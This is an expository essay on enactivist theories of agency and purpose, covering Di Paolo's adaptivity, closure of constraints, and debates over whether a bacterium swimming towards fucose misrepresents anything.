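Weber and Varela had tried to derive an organism's purposes from autopoiesis. In 2005 the cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo accepted their conclusion but argued that autopoiesis alone could not support it. Over the next decade he and others tried to state what a system needs, besides producing itself, to have goals of its own.

### Better and worse

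*Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency* (Di Paolo, 2005) starts from Maturana and Varela's claim that autopoiesis is all or nothing. A cell with a minute to live is producing itself just as a well-fed cell is, so both meet the standard of autopoiesis equally well. Varela wanted to say that a high sugar concentration is better for a bacterium than a low one, but the bacterium is autopoietic in both, so autopoiesis cannot be what makes the high concentration better.

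Self-producing systems are often robust, but that doesn't show they have goals either. The ring in the 1974 computer model survives many gaps, but it does not change its behavior when it has few spare links left and the next gap is likely to destroy it.

Di Paolo called the missing condition adaptivity. A system is adaptive if, when its state is close enough to the limit of viability, it distinguishes changes that move it towards the limit from changes that move it away. It must also reverse any movement towards the limit before reaching it.

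Suppose a bacterium dies if its energy store $x$ falls to 2 units. It spends 1 unit a minute on upkeep and takes in $f$ units a minute from its food, so that

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = f - 1$$

The bacterium starts with a store of 10 units in a thin patch where $f$ is 0.6, and the store falls by 0.4 a minute. If the bacterium does nothing, it remains fully autopoietic until it dies after 20 minutes.

An adaptive bacterium starts swimming when its store is below 5 units and falling, which happens after 12.5 minutes. Swimming uses a further 0.1 units a minute, so the store then falls by 0.5 a minute. Four minutes later, with 3 units left, the bacterium reaches a patch where $f$ is 1.3. It stops swimming there, and its store rises by 0.3 a minute.

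The bacterium swims when its store is at 4 units and falling, but stays put when its store is at 4 units and rising. A cell that swam whenever its store was below 5 would leave the good patch as soon as it got there. This is why Di Paolo's definition refers to trends as well as states. The definition also differs from Ashby's account, in which the second feedback loop acts only after a variable has crossed its limit.

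Maturana and Varela had left all judgments of better and worse to the observer. With adaptivity, the organism makes some of these judgments itself. A biologist could test this by bringing the store to 4 units from above in one trial and from below in another, and checking whether the cell behaves differently. If it does, the cell itself is distinguishing improvement from decline.

But many gas boilers also do this kind of sorting. Their frost protection lights the burner when the water inside has cooled to about 5 °C, which counters a dangerous trend before ice can burst the pipes. Yet few people would say that a boiler cares about its pipes. Di Paolo has to answer that adaptivity counts only in a system whose limits come from its own self-production. A boiler's limits do not, since its metal would survive a mild winter with the power off. Adaptivity therefore explains how things can be better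 or worse by degrees, but the claim that they are better or worse *for the system* still rests on self-production.

### Networks that would run down

Enactivists also loosened the requirement of self-production. Autopoiesis concerns molecules and a physical boundary, and they wanted a concept that could also apply to nervous systems and habits. Di Paolo and Thompson (2012) describe the resulting concept, autonomy, as an extension of the autopoietic framework and perhaps a departure from it. An autonomous system is operationally closed and precarious.

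A network of processes is operationally closed if every process in it depends on at least one other process in the network and enables at least one other. In a cell, building enzymes depends on taking in nutrients through the membrane, and building the membrane depends on enzymes. Sunlight warming the water around the cell is outside the network, because it enables the cell's processes but does not depend on them. The cell's waste heat also warms the water, and this warming is outside the network too if nothing in the cell depends on it.

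The network is precarious if its processes would run down without the rest of the network. A cell's chemistry is precarious because enzymes break down and nothing replaces them without the rest of the cell. The four units of Ashby's homeostat, by contrast, acted on one another constantly, but each had its own power and would have kept running alone.

*The theoretical foundations of enaction* (Beer and Di Paolo, 2023) distinguishes three kinds of fragility that "precarious" can mean, and illustrates them with a glider in the Game of Life. Roughly, fragility is systemic if some disturbances destroy the system as a whole, processual if the system's processes stop without one another's support, and thermodynamic if the system decays without a flow of energy.

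A glider is fragile as a whole, since one live cell in the wrong place can destroy it. Its processes also need support, because a live cell on its own dies at the next step. But by that standard the block, a square of four live cells that never changes, is fragile too. It also repairs itself, because if one of its cells dies, the gap has exactly three live neighbours and a new cell appears there at the next step. In Conway's Game of Life, then, a pattern that looks like a crystal can be closed, dependent on mutual support and self-repairing. Conway's rules contain no energy, so they can offer only an analogue of thermodynamic fragility, the kind Jonas thought most important.

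A candle flame has all three kinds. A draught can blow it out, its processes depend on one another, and it goes out without fuel. It also seems to be operationally closed, because the burning, the vaporising wax and the rising hot gas sustain one another, and if any one stops, the others soon stop too.

A flame is not autopoietic because it does not produce a boundary that contains it. Enactivists lost this reason for excluding flames when they replaced autopoiesis with closure and precariousness. That left adaptivity as the only condition that might distinguish a flame from a bacterium.

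### Three conditions for agency

In *Defining Agency* (2009), Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde combined these ideas into a definition of an agent. They complained that existing definitions relied on undefined words like "action" and "goal". Their own definition has three conditions, which are each necessary and together sufficient.

**Individuality.** An agent must distinguish itself from its surroundings. A desk, a lamp and a computer form one "workplace" only because people find it useful to group them. Barandiaran and colleagues argue that if every individual needed an observer to pick it out, the observer would need another observer, and so on without end. So something must be an individual without an observer. This is a good reply to the view that all boundaries depend on an observer, but it shows only that some individuals define themselves, and those might be people rather than bacteria.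 Barandiaran and colleagues base their case for bacteria on closure, since a biologist can find out which processes depend on one another.

**Interactional asymmetry** requires an agent to be a source of its own activity. The agent need not supply the energy, contrary to what the cyberneticists thought in 1943. A gliding bird is acting even though the wind supplies most of the energy. Statistical measures of influence also don't settle whether a system is the source of its activity, because someone diving off a cliff and someone falling off it move in almost the same way for nearly the whole descent.

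Barandiaran and colleagues therefore define asymmetry by who changes the terms of the interaction:

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = F_Q(S,E) \qquad \frac{dE}{dt} = G_Q(S,E) \qquad \Delta p = H_T(S), \quad p \in Q$$

Here $S$ is the state of the agent, $E$ is the state of the environment and $Q$ is the set of conditions that govern how they affect each other. The first two equations are symmetrical, but the third is asymmetrical because during some interval $T$ the agent's own state changes one of the conditions, $p$. The diver's muscles push her off the edge, and she then interacts with air instead of rock. The environment can change such conditions too, as when the edge crumbles, but an agent does so repeatedly and systematically. Barandiaran and colleagues admit that this account of asymmetry is incomplete.

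**Normativity.** The agent must regulate the interaction by a norm of its own. Parkinson's tremors come from the person's own body, but they are not actions because they are not directed at anything. Barandiaran and colleagues say that an agent can fail by its own norm, unlike a planet, which cannot fail to follow the laws of nature. They derive the norm from precariousness. Whatever an organism is doing, "there is something that it ought to do" in order to continue.

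They apply the conditions to several cases. A kitten being warmed by its mother is an individual, and the warming meets one of its needs, but the mother is the one acting, so the kitten fails the asymmetry condition. (A cold kitten that cries for her might do better on this condition.) A cell that takes in water by passive osmosis also fails it. A bacterium that steers by its metabolism meets all three conditions.

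Here is how the conditions seem to apply to the thermostat and the flame, with their verdict on the bacterium for comparison:

| System | Individuality | Interactional asymmetry | Normativity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No: its parts last without one another | Arguably yes: it switches the heater | No: someone else sets the dial |
| Candle flame | Yes, if closure and precariousness are enough | Doubtful | It can go out, but may not regulate anything to prevent this |
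| Bacterium steering by its metabolism | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The thermostat is an easy case, but whether the flame counts as an agent depends on how strictly one reads the definition. In its final form, the definition requires a system to alter the conditions of its interaction with the environment in a way that helps maintain some of its own processes. A modern candle has a plaited wick, which curls over as it burns so that the tip reaches the hot edge of the flame and burns away. Otherwise the wick would grow too long and the flame would smoke and flicker. The flame therefore alters the length of its wick in a way that helps it burn steadily, and on a literal reading of the definition this comes close to making it an agent.

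One could reply that the candle maker chose the plait, or that the flame fails Di Paolo's 2005 definition because it does not respond to the trend in its own condition. The second reply is better, since natural selection shaped the bacterium's mechanisms much as the candle maker chose the plait. If this reply works, the bacterium differs from the flame in how it regulates itself, rather than in having a stake in continuing, which both have.

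The definition is also meant to give necessary conditions, but the argument that they are necessary is weaker. Barandiaran and colleagues start from ordinary uses of words like "action" and find that something seems to be missing when a condition fails. This works for tremors, which serve no norm, but less well for a homing torpedo, which follows a norm that came from someone else. Barandiaran and colleagues would deny that the torpedo is an agent, but the cyberneticists would not have shared that intuition.

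Barrett raises a more general doubt about whether adaptivity and agency bring genuine teleology back into biology. He grants that they clarify the link between making oneself and making sense of one's surroundings, but thinks they may only explain in a more sophisticated way why organisms seem to have purposes.

### A cell that steers by its metabolism

In the 2009 paper, Barandiaran and colleagues specify that the bacterium's movement must depend on its metabolism, which makes it somewhat different from the best-known example of a purposeful microbe. They add in a footnote that a subsystem which regulates by a fixed norm, whatever the state of the whole, acts as an external constraint on the agent. This counts against using the best-known example to show that a microbe has purposes.

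The biochemist Julius Adler had shown in *Chemoreceptors in Bacteria* (1969) that *E. coli* swims towards some chemicals that it cannot use. D-fucose, for example, which resembles the sugar galactose, attracts the bacterium but gives it no energy. Mutants that could not metabolise galactose still swam towards it. The cell's receptors respond to certain molecules and influence its swimming whether or not those molecules benefit it. If the footnote is right, much of what *E. coli* does when it "seeks food" is the work of a subsystem with a fixed setting, rather like a thermostat. *E. coli* is a mixed case, though, because it has other receptors, such as Aer, that respond to changes in its energy metabolism.

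Earlier models of chemotaxis, or movement guided by chemicals, had followed Adler in treating it as independent of metabolism. In *A Minimal Model of Metabolism-Based Chemotaxis* (2010), Matthew Egbert, Barandiaran and Di Paolo explored the alternative by simulating a protocell whose metabolism guides its swimming. They aimed to make it the simplest such protocell. The cell's reactions maintain it, and their state influences how it moves.

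They reported that even a very simple metabolism could produce chemotaxis of varying sophistication. The model also reproduced several patterns biologists had observed in bacteria whose chemotaxis depends on metabolism.

The arrangement is useful when a cell meets a sugar that none of its ancestors encountered. A cell that steers by receptors will ignore the sugar if it has no receptor for it, however nourishing the sugar is. If a cell steers by its metabolism and can digest the sugar, its metabolism speeds up and its swimming changes accordingly. A poison that slows its metabolism will also affect its swimming, even if the cell has no detector for it. A sugar the cell cannot digest, such as fucose, will affect neither its metabolism nor its swimming.

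So the cell's behaviour depends on what actually helps it survive, rather than on a chemical that usually accompanies that benefit. This answers the objection that someone else must have specified the cell's goals. But the programmers still chose the rule that connects metabolism to swimming, and with the opposite rule the same metabolism would have steered the cell away from food. The simulation shows that self-maintenance can guide behaviour directly, which makes the kind of agent enactivists favour physically plausible. It cannot show that survival matters to the cell, because a sceptic would expect the same movements. It also leaves open whether such a cell is *about* its food in a way that allows for error.

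### Constraints that maintain one another

Besides the flame, the water cycle is also a problem for the definition of operational closure, which it seems to satisfy. Rain feeds rivers, rivers feed the sea, and the sea feeds the clouds that bring more rain. Each process would stop if the others did, yet few people would say that the water cycle has goals.

Philosophers and theoretical biologists working on the "organisational account" have tried to fix this. In *Biological organisation as closure of constraints*, Montévil and Mossio (2015) argue that autopoietic theory never made clear what sort of closure distinguishes organisms from other causal cycles. They address this by separating processes, in which matter and energy change, from the constraints that channel those changes.

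An object $C$ is a constraint on a process in which $A$ becomes $B$, at a time scale $\tau$, if it meets two conditions:

- $C$ makes a difference to how $A$ becomes $B$ at that time scale.
- The aspects of $C$ that make this difference are unchanged by the process at the same time scale.

An enzyme is a constraint on the reaction it speeds up. It binds to the reacting molecules and changes shape, but returns to its original state when the reaction ends. Blood vessels constrain the movement of oxygen, which would otherwise only diffuse, and their shape does not change in the time blood takes to circulate. Over longer periods, enzymes fall apart and vessels grow. So something is a constraint only in relation to a particular process and time scale.

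Montévil and Mossio argue that the constraint in the heart is its architecture, which directs the energy of a beat and is nearly the same after the beat as before it. The energy comes from chemicals in the heart muscle, which the beat uses up. This is their reply to an apparent counterexample, that the heart seems to give its own energy to the blood.

Since constraints wear out, something has to replace or repair them. One constraint depends on a second if the second channels a process that produces or maintains the first. For example, an enzyme depends on ribosomes, the cell's protein-building structures, which assemble it without being used up. A set of constraints is closed if each one depends directly on at least one other in the set and helps to produce or maintain at least one other. A closed set counts as a single system only if it cannot be split into two closed sets.

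In a bacterium, for instance, ribosomes build the enzymes, the enzymes help make the ribosomes and the membrane, and the membrane keeps in the materials that the ribosomes work on. The glass wall of a culture flask also constrains the bacterium, but the bacterium does nothing to maintain the wall, so the wall is outside the system.

This condition excludes the water cycle. Clouds, rain and rivers turn into one another, so they are stages of a process, not constraints on it. The main constraints are the ground and the sun, which the cycle does not maintain. This is mostly right, although rivers carve the beds that channel them. A river and its bed therefore form a small loop in which the flow helps shape its own constraint, but they lack a network of different constraints that depend on one another.

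The flame is much like the river. Its column of rising gas lasts for hours, while each bit of gas passes through in a moment, so the column may count as a constraint that the flow maintains. But it is hard to find another constraint in the flame that the column both depends on and sustains. The wick and the solid wax are also constraints, but the flame consumes them.

Nobody has a complete list of the constraints in even the simplest cell, so Montévil and Mossio suggest ascribing closure only to the largest set of mutually dependent constraints that biologists can describe. But organisms depend on one another, so this set could extend beyond a single organism. They exclude looser partnerships, such as a group of people in which some hunt and others cook, by requiring direct dependence, and they treat closer partnerships between organisms separately. Philosophers have since used constraint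 closure for other purposes, and Kathryn Nave relies on it in her critique of the free energy principle.

### From closure to purpose

In *What makes biological organisation teleological?* (2014, printed in *Synthese* in 2017), Mossio and Bich argue that closure gives organisms purposes of their own. An organism's activity helps maintain the conditions in which it can exist, an idea they sum up as "biological systems are what they do". The heart, for example, circulates the blood that keeps the body alive, including the heart itself. Mossio and Bich identify the organism's goal with these conditions of existence.

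Mossio and Bich argue that a knife's purpose comes from outside it, because cutting does not keep the knife in existence. They use the same argument against cybernetics. The 1943 cybernetic definition identifies a goal by the range within which a mechanism keeps some variable, regardless of whether an engineer chose that range or the system would cease to exist outside it. Mossio and Bich think this distinction is exactly what separates a machine's goals from an organism's.

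On their account, closure matters because external conditions are enough to determine what happens in a simple cycle. Given the sun, the ground and the water, the water cycle follows. In an organism, the constraints that determine what happens are themselves products of the organisation, so the organism helps to determine itself. Villalobos and Ward said this of every physical system, but it holds of organisms in a stronger sense. A stone's make-up determines how it breaks, but the stone, unlike an organism, did not produce that make-up.

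This is the clearest account so far of what organisms have and flames may lack. It can be checked, at least in principle, and unlike Jonas's account, it does not appeal to sympathy with other living things. It also defines each part's function as what that part does as a constraint within the closed system, so biologists can say what a heart is for without studying its ancestry.

The weak point in Mossio and Bich's argument is the step from closure to goals. They say that one can *interpret* an organism's conditions of existence as its goal because its existence depends on the effects of its activity. A critic can accept everything they say about constraints and still ask why this dependence should amount to a goal. They reply in part that biology needs the concept. They argue that accounts based on natural selection already presuppose organisms that keep themselves alive, so there must be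 a more basic kind of purpose than selection provides. But these accounts presuppose only that organisms maintain themselves, so answering the critic still takes a further argument that self-maintenance is purposive.

The account also has some difficulty explaining how a part can fail. If a part has a function only because it is helping to maintain the organism, a stopped heart no longer has the function it is failing to perform. A defender can reply that the rest of the body still needs blood pumped, which seems reasonable for the few minutes before the body dies.

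The Pacific salmon is as much of a problem here as it was for Jonas, because spawning does not maintain the fish that does it. Cristian Saborido, Mossio and Alvaro Moreno proposed in 2011 that the relevant organisation can extend over more than one generation, so that reproduction helps to maintain it. This accounts for spawning, but if the self-maintaining organisation includes parents and offspring, it is less clear that the purpose of spawning belongs to the individual salmon.

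Mossio and Bich accept that ecosystems and partnerships between species might achieve closure and would then have purposes. They think anything else that achieved closure would probably be complex enough to be alive or nearly alive. They report that researchers disagree about whether flames and similar systems, which keep their form only while energy flows through them, constrain themselves at all. If such systems did constrain themselves, the organisational account would have to admit purposes outside biology.

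### Is mind an enriched form of life?

Thompson (2007), in *Mind in Life*, argues that life and mind share basic principles of organisation, and that the distinctive features of mind are an enriched version of features already present in life. This is a stronger form of life-mind continuity than the claim that minds evolved from simpler living things, which hardly anyone disputes.

Thompson accepted Di Paolo's point that sense-making requires adaptivity. With that addition, he held that bacteria already make sense of their surroundings, and that animals with nervous systems do so in far more complicated ways. He thought this continuity between simple and complex organisms also included experience. Following Jonas, he thought that the concern people feel for their own continued existence begins in metabolism.

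The philosopher Michael Wheeler, who had defended a continuity between life and mind in the 1990s, objected that Thompson's kind of enactivism conflicts with the extended mind hypothesis. Andy Clark and David Chalmers proposed that hypothesis in 1998. In their example, Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease, writes down what he needs to know in a notebook and consults it as other people consult their memories. They argued that the notebook is part of his mind.

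Wheeler argued, roughly, that if cognition is the sense-making of a self-producing system, then the cognitive system must be the living system, which ends at the boundary it makes for itself. On this view, Otto's notebook cannot be part of his mind because it is outside that boundary. Wheeler preferred a functionalist view, on which a thing belongs to a mind because of the job it does, whatever it is made of and whether or not it is alive. He concluded that one could not accept both enactivism and the extended mind.

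Di Paolo answered in *Extended Life* (2009) that the cognitive system and the organism need not have the same boundary. He argued that cognition is a relation between an organism and its world, and that a relation is not located inside either of the things it relates. He also argued that life itself can extend beyond the body in some respects, as with insects that breathe under water by carrying a bubble of air. The insect's metabolism does not produce the bubble, but the bubble changes what the insect can survive.

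The reply shows that enactivists do not have to confine the mind to the body, but it does not refute Wheeler's functionalism, because it does not explain why a nonliving system that did the same cognitive jobs would lack a mind. By 2009, Di Paolo was no longer committed to the view that only living things can be agents. The definition he wrote with Barandiaran and Rohde also allows other closed, precarious networks, such as patterns of activity in the brain or social habits. A habit can resemble an organism in that practising it makes it easier to practise, and it fades if its owner stops.

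Barandiaran has kept to this wider view. His *Emergence and Autonomous Agency* (2025) traces agency from self-maintaining protocells, through self-sustaining patterns of sensing and moving, to human autonomy. In *I Act Therefore I Live?*, Tomczyk points out that the three conditions of 2009 do not mention being alive. She argues that they are therefore better suited than definitions based on intention for showing that groups, or people combined with machines, are autonomous agents.

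If self-maintenance is necessary, then, a system must maintain some pattern that would otherwise disappear, but that pattern need not be a body. Otto's notebook would survive for years in a drawer, so it does not meet this condition by itself, but his habit of consulting it might.

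## Whether acting to survive is being about something

In *Intention* (1957), the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe imagined a man shopping from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If both lists include butter but the basket holds margarine, the shopper's mistake is in what he did, and he can't correct it by changing his list. The detective's mistake is in what he wrote. Philosophers call this a difference in direction of fit. Goals resemble the shopper's list because the world should come to match them, while beliefs resemble the detective's list because they should match the world.

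If enactivists are right that a bacterium has the goal of staying alive, it has something like a shopper's list of things to buy, and it can fail to meet that goal by starving. It may still have nothing that represents how things are, as a detective's list of what the shopper bought does.

The sugar fucose makes a good test because it attracted *E. coli* in Adler's experiments without feeding it. When the cell swims up a fucose gradient, has it made a mistake? If so, what is it wrong about, and by whose standard?

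### One signal with two causes

A protein between the cell's two membranes binds galactose, which the cell can eat, and the bound protein acts on a receptor that makes tumbling less likely. Fucose fits the same protein, but less tightly. At concentration $c$, the fraction of these proteins that hold a molecule is

$$\frac{c}{c+K}$$

where $K$ is the concentration that fills half of them. Suppose $K$ is 1 for galactose and 100 for fucose. When galactose rises from 1 to 2, the filled fraction goes from 1/2 to 2/3, and the cell tumbles less. When fucose rises from 100 to 200, the fraction again goes from 1/2 to 2/3, and the cell does the same thing.

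The signal therefore correlates with "more galactose or more fucose", and since one of them is always present when it occurs, the signal is never wrong. Galactose causes it more often in the gut, but that doesn't establish that the signal means galactose, because in a tube that contains only fucose, fucose causes it every time. A signal can be wrong only if there is something it *ought* to go with, and frequencies show only what it usually goes with.

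The philosophers Hutto and Myin call the general difficulty the hard problem of content in *Evolving Enactivism* (2017), having already posed it in *Radicalizing Enactivism* (2013). A naturalistic theory of content can use only what the sciences already recognise, such as correlations and similarities of structure. Both are common in nature, but neither provides a standard of correctness by itself. Hutto and Myin sometimes present the problem as a conflict between naturalism and informational content. *The Emergence of Ur-Intentionality* (2024) corrects this by pointing out that they accept that natural things carry information about one another in the sense of covarying, but reject the step from covariance to content. Salis (2022), in *The given and the hard problem of content*, compares this with Wilfrid Sellars's argument that perceptual episodes alone cannot justify perceptual knowledge.

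### What the receptor was selected for

Teleosemantics takes the missing standard from natural selection. Ruth Millikan developed the idea in *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984), and Fred Dretske a version of it in *Misrepresentation* (1986). Roughly, a mechanism's function is whatever its ancestors did that explains why organisms still have it. A stopped heart still has the function of pumping, because stopping does not change its ancestry. The organisational account had more trouble explaining why a stopped heart keeps its function. In the same way, a signal can have the function of occurring when some condition holds, and the signal is false if it occurs when the condition does not hold.

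Dretske's example was a marine bacterium that can live only without oxygen. Schlicht (2018), in *Does Separating Intentionality From Mental Representation Imply Radical Enactivism?*, describes how tiny internal magnets guide it away from the surface, towards geomagnetic north in the northern hemisphere and south in the southern. If someone moves a southern bacterium to the northern hemisphere, its magnets lead it up into water that kills it. Dretske thought this was a plausible case of misrepresentation.

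But one could also say that the magnets' only job is to line up with the magnetic field, which they do perfectly on the way to the surface. Jerry Fodor made the same point about frogs, which snap at flies and also at other small dark things that move. He argued that selection favoured frogs that caught flies, but would have favoured them equally whether their visual states meant "fly", "food" or "small dark moving thing".

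Millikan looks at the part of the system that uses the signal. In *E. coli* this is the machinery that drives the flagella, which responds to the signal by keeping the cell swimming in the same direction. This helped the cell's ancestors when there was food in that direction, so the signal means something like "food this way". In a fucose gradient, the signal is false. But the part that produces the signal may only have the job of detecting molecules that fit the binding protein. Fucose fits, so by that standard there is no error. A third option, which Hutto and Myin take from Goode and Griffiths, is to treat the descriptions as complementary and include them all in the content. The signal would then be right about the molecule's shape and wrong about its food value.

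According to a review of *Radicalizing Enactivism* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Hutto and Myin argue that theories that rely on what a signal indicates assume that meanings already exist in nature for organisms to pick up. They argue that theories that rely on how the organism uses the signal have trouble choosing between descriptions of what it is about, such as "food" and "molecule of this shape". Millikan's version of the second approach handles this problem better than the objection suggests, because it gives a reason to prefer "food". Swimming towards molecules of this shape would not have helped a cell leave descendants unless it got food by doing so.

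### What the cell needs now

Mark Bickhard's interactivism derives norms from a system's present condition. *The interactivist model* (Bickhard, 2008) starts with two ways things can be stable. An atom stays as it is until something hits it hard enough. A flame or a cell is far from thermodynamic equilibrium, so it lasts only while something keeps it going, and whatever helps keep it going has a function for that system. A flame helps keep itself going by drawing in air. A bacterium can also switch between swimming and tumbling as conditions change.

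Interactivism explains truth and falsity in terms of this switching. A cell that keeps swimming is relying on conditions in which swimming helps, and those conditions may not hold. In more complex animals, an internal state can indicate that an interaction is currently possible, but the interaction may not go as indicated. The bacterium in the fucose gradient is wrong, by the standard of its own continued existence, about whether swimming on will help it.

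This derives a norm from a fact, which philosophers influenced by David Hume think is impossible. Bickhard replies that the usual argument falsely assumes that any new term in a conclusion can be replaced by a definition in the terms of the premises, so that factual premises lead only to factual conclusions. But the axioms of geometry define "point" and "line" by their relations to each other, without providing a phrase that could replace either word. This removes one argument against deriving norms from facts, but it does not show that needing to keep going produces a norm.

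Interactivism also requires that a system be able, at least potentially, to detect its own errors, since otherwise it could not use them to guide action or to learn. Rats meet this condition. A rat that becomes ill after eating a new food avoids that taste afterwards, so the bad outcome has changed its response to the cue. It is less clear whether *E. coli* meets it. A receptor sensitive to the cell's energy metabolism may get a hungry cell to leave the fucose, but this doesn't change its response to fucose, and the next gradient will attract it just as strongly.

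The requirement is a good one because it means the animal can detect the error, as well as the biologist watching it. But machines can meet it too. A gas boiler that checks for a flame after making a spark, and shuts its valve if there is none, detects that its own action has failed. As with Di Paolo's adaptivity, the reason to exclude the boiler would be that it does not keep itself in existence.

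### A bacterium with no ancestors

In *Knowing One's Own Mind* (1987), Donald Davidson imagined that lightning destroys him beside a swamp and, by coincidence, turns a dead tree into an exact physical copy of him. This Swampman walks home, greets Davidson's friends and seems to write philosophy. Davidson denied that the copy has thoughts, because nothing in its past has connected its words with things. He was thinking of learning, but the case tests any theory that bases mental content on history.

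Suppose lightning makes a copy of an *E. coli* cell, with the same receptors, and the copy swims up the same fucose gradient. On a teleosemantic view, its receptors have no function, so it can't be wrong about fucose or right about galactose. Millikan accepted this consequence in 1984 for an accidental double of a person, which she said would have no beliefs. On Bickhard's view, the copy must keep itself going from its first moment, so it can make the same error as the original.

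The teleosemantic conclusion is hard to believe because no experiment on the two cells could tell them apart. Hutto and Myin point out that contents fixed by history are not causes. They can help explain why an organism has a mechanism, but not how the mechanism works. A defender can reply that the theory is about actual organisms, none of which came from lightning, just as chemists identify water with H₂O without considering imaginary liquids that resemble it.

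The case is also a problem for theories based on present needs. The copy could survive without ever meeting galactose in a tube that has a fucose gradient and some other food spread evenly through the water. Its response to the receptor signal would never help it there. If a part's function is what it contributes now, the signal has no function in this tube and so cannot fail to perform one.

The response would help if the water contained galactose, but it would do harm if the galactose always came with a poison. To say that the signal is for finding food, we therefore have to decide which surroundings are normal for the cell. The copy's chemistry does not settle this, but the original's ancestry does, because its ancestors lived where following such signals led to food. Present self-maintenance may explain why a failure is bad for this cell, but history is a better basis for specifying what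 the signal has failed to do.

Kirchhoff and Froese (2017) use both accounts in *Where There is Life There is Mind*. They first describe basic minds as evolved for directedness without semantic content, and then ground them in autopoiesis and adaptivity. The two accounts agree about ordinary organisms but not about the copy, which has the self-production and adaptivity but no evolutionary past.

### Failing without being wrong

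Hutto and Myin accept that selection gives organisms norms, but deny that these are norms of truth. A heart can fail to pump without being false. Some people sneeze in bright sunlight, which does nothing useful, but the sneeze doesn't involve a false belief about dust. Likewise, the receptor signal can fail to lead to food without misdescribing the water.

Hutto and Myin therefore keep the teleosemantic appeal to selection history but drop the claim that this history gives states content. They call the result teleosemiotics. On this view, the cell is directed at certain things because selection has shaped it to respond to them, but none of its states represents those things as being any particular way. They call this basic directedness Ur-intentionality, an idea they trace to earlier work by Carl Sachs and Hans Muller. The cell in the fucose gradient misfires by the standard of what worked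 for its ancestors, but it does not misrepresent anything.

Hutto and Myin hold that content requires public symbols and a practice of making claims, in which people hold one another accountable for whether their claims are true. This account would be circular if all intentionality required content, because taking part in a social practice requires cognition, and cognition requires intentionality. Hutto and Myin deny that all intentionality requires content. Critics also object that if correlations and functions cannot produce content, social behaviour should not be able to either. Hutto and Myin reply that they can draw on more sciences, including anthropology and developmental psychology.

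The reply is partly convincing, because people correct one another's claims and nothing corrects a bacterium's signal in that way. But drawing on more sciences does not explain how correction turns noises into claims. Thompson (2018), reviewing *Evolving Enactivism*, objected that Hutto and Myin neither model this process nor explain how public symbols could arise among creatures whose minds had no content.

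The neuroscientist Eric Thomson raised a different objection in an exchange with Hutto and Myin. A young songbird listens to an adult's song and may not sing until months later. Its first attempts are poor, but unless it is deaf, it gradually comes to match the adult's song. Thomson argued that the bird must have stored a representation of the song and compared its own singing with it. Myin replied that hearing the song changes the bird's brain in specific ways that shape its later learning, and that this explains the result without any stored content.

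The bird does seem to compare the two, but it uses the comparison to correct its singing, not its memory, so the memory works like the shopper's list. It would work like the detective's if something in the bird counted as having got the adult's song wrong. But a bird that had memorised the song badly would go on practising the wrong song. Thomson's example is good evidence that the bird stores a standard, but weaker evidence that it has a state that can be false.

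Removing content also makes it harder to say what is mental about basic minds. *Critical Notice of Hutto and Myin Radicalizing Enactivism* asks how contentless cognition differs from wrestling, in which two bodies continually respond to each other. The sun also warms a person's hair, and that is not perception. In *The enactive approach*, Noë (2021) accuses Hutto and Myin of eliminating the problem they should have solved. They can answer that selection has given the frog's response to flies a target, which the warming of hair lacks. They respond to the charge that this leaves only stimulus and response by appealing to Fulda (2017), who argues in *Natural Agency* that bacteria are neither automata nor full cognisers.

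Thompson rejects the idea of contentless minds for another reason. He thinks Hutto and Myin conflate two questions, whether there can be content without correctness conditions and whether there can be correctness conditions without representations. In the phenomenological tradition he draws on, an intentional state always has content because its object always appears to the agent in some way. A log, for example, may appear as something to sit on. This depends on the log and the viewer's body, and doesn't require an internal state that stands for the log. Thompson also denies that selection alone can explain biological norms, which he thinks depend on the organism's autonomy.

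This dispute is partly about the word "content". If content means correctness conditions, as it usually does in this debate, then Thompson's modes of presentation need not be content. Hutto and Myin also allow that things can look or feel a certain way to a creature. But Thompson still faces a question about fucose, whichever word he uses. The cell's receptors respond to fucose and galactose in the same way, but its metabolism handles them differently. If how a thing appears to the cell depends on what the cell can do with it, we need to know which of these abilities counts.

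### The agent and its parts

Schlicht agrees with Hutto and Myin that intentionality and representation are different, but he keeps representation in basic cognition. He holds that whole agents are directed at things, while their mental states and the mechanisms behind them represent. On his account, Dretske's bacterium is directed at oxygen-free water, but its magnets represent nothing, partly because they allow no flexibility in its behavior. A creature with suitable mechanisms, most likely a nervous system, can also be directed at things that do not exist, such as centaurs.

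This division is useful because it lets a biologist study what an organism is seeking without first deciding what its molecules mean. It also leaves room for artificial agents, which the claim that mind and life are the same would exclude. But it is unclear what the bacterium in the fucose gradient is directed at. Schlicht holds that metabolic needs guide an organism's directedness, which suggests that the cell is directed at food. There is no food, though, and he suggests that creatures without representations can be directed only at things that exist. If the cell is directed at fucose instead, its directedness no longer follows its needs. Scheffler's cat at the empty mousehole is easier for Schlicht to explain, because a cat's brain may well represent the absent mouse.

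He also suggests that cognition might require a central control system that combines information from several sources, which bacteria may lack. But several kinds of receptor in *E. coli* act on the same tumbling machinery, so the cell does combine information to some extent, and the criterion would need a threshold for how much is enough.

In *Nano-intentionality*, Fitch (2008) attributes a microscopic form of aboutness only to eukaryotic cells, which have a nucleus and make up animals and plants. Such a cell can rearrange its own material in response to damage, food and its individual experience. Fitch argues that neurons have this ability, that higher forms of intentionality are built on it, and that no existing computer has it. The blog Conscious Entities (2008) doubted that a cell's responsiveness amounts to directedness, and asked why a computer could not simulate the parts of an amoeba.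 It also noted that much of the power of intentionality seems to come from how neurons process information together.

That last observation is the most damaging. When a child is afraid of a ghost, a neuron in the child's brain that repairs itself may be directed at its own survival, but its responsiveness to damage does not help explain how the fear comes to be about ghosts. The organisation of many neurons has to explain that, and it might do so even if single neurons were not directed at anything.

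Most of these philosophers do not discuss fucose, but their accounts seem to imply the following verdicts on the cell that swims towards it and on the copy that lightning made:

| Account | Is the cell wrong? | By what standard? | Same for the copy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation alone | No | None | Yes |
| Dretske | Yes, if the receptor's job is to indicate galactose | What selection favoured it for indicating | No, the copy has no functions |
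| Millikan | Yes, about food in that direction | What made the response useful to its ancestors | No, for the same reason |
| Bickhard | Yes, about whether swimming on will help | Its own continuation | Yes |
| Hutto and Myin | No, but its response misfires | What selection shaped it to target | No, nothing shaped the copy |
| Thompson | It may respond badly, without misrepresenting | Its own autonomous activity | Yes |
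| Schlicht | No, but it fails to meet a need | Its metabolic needs | Yes |
| Fitch | No verdict, as it is not eukaryotic | None | Yes |

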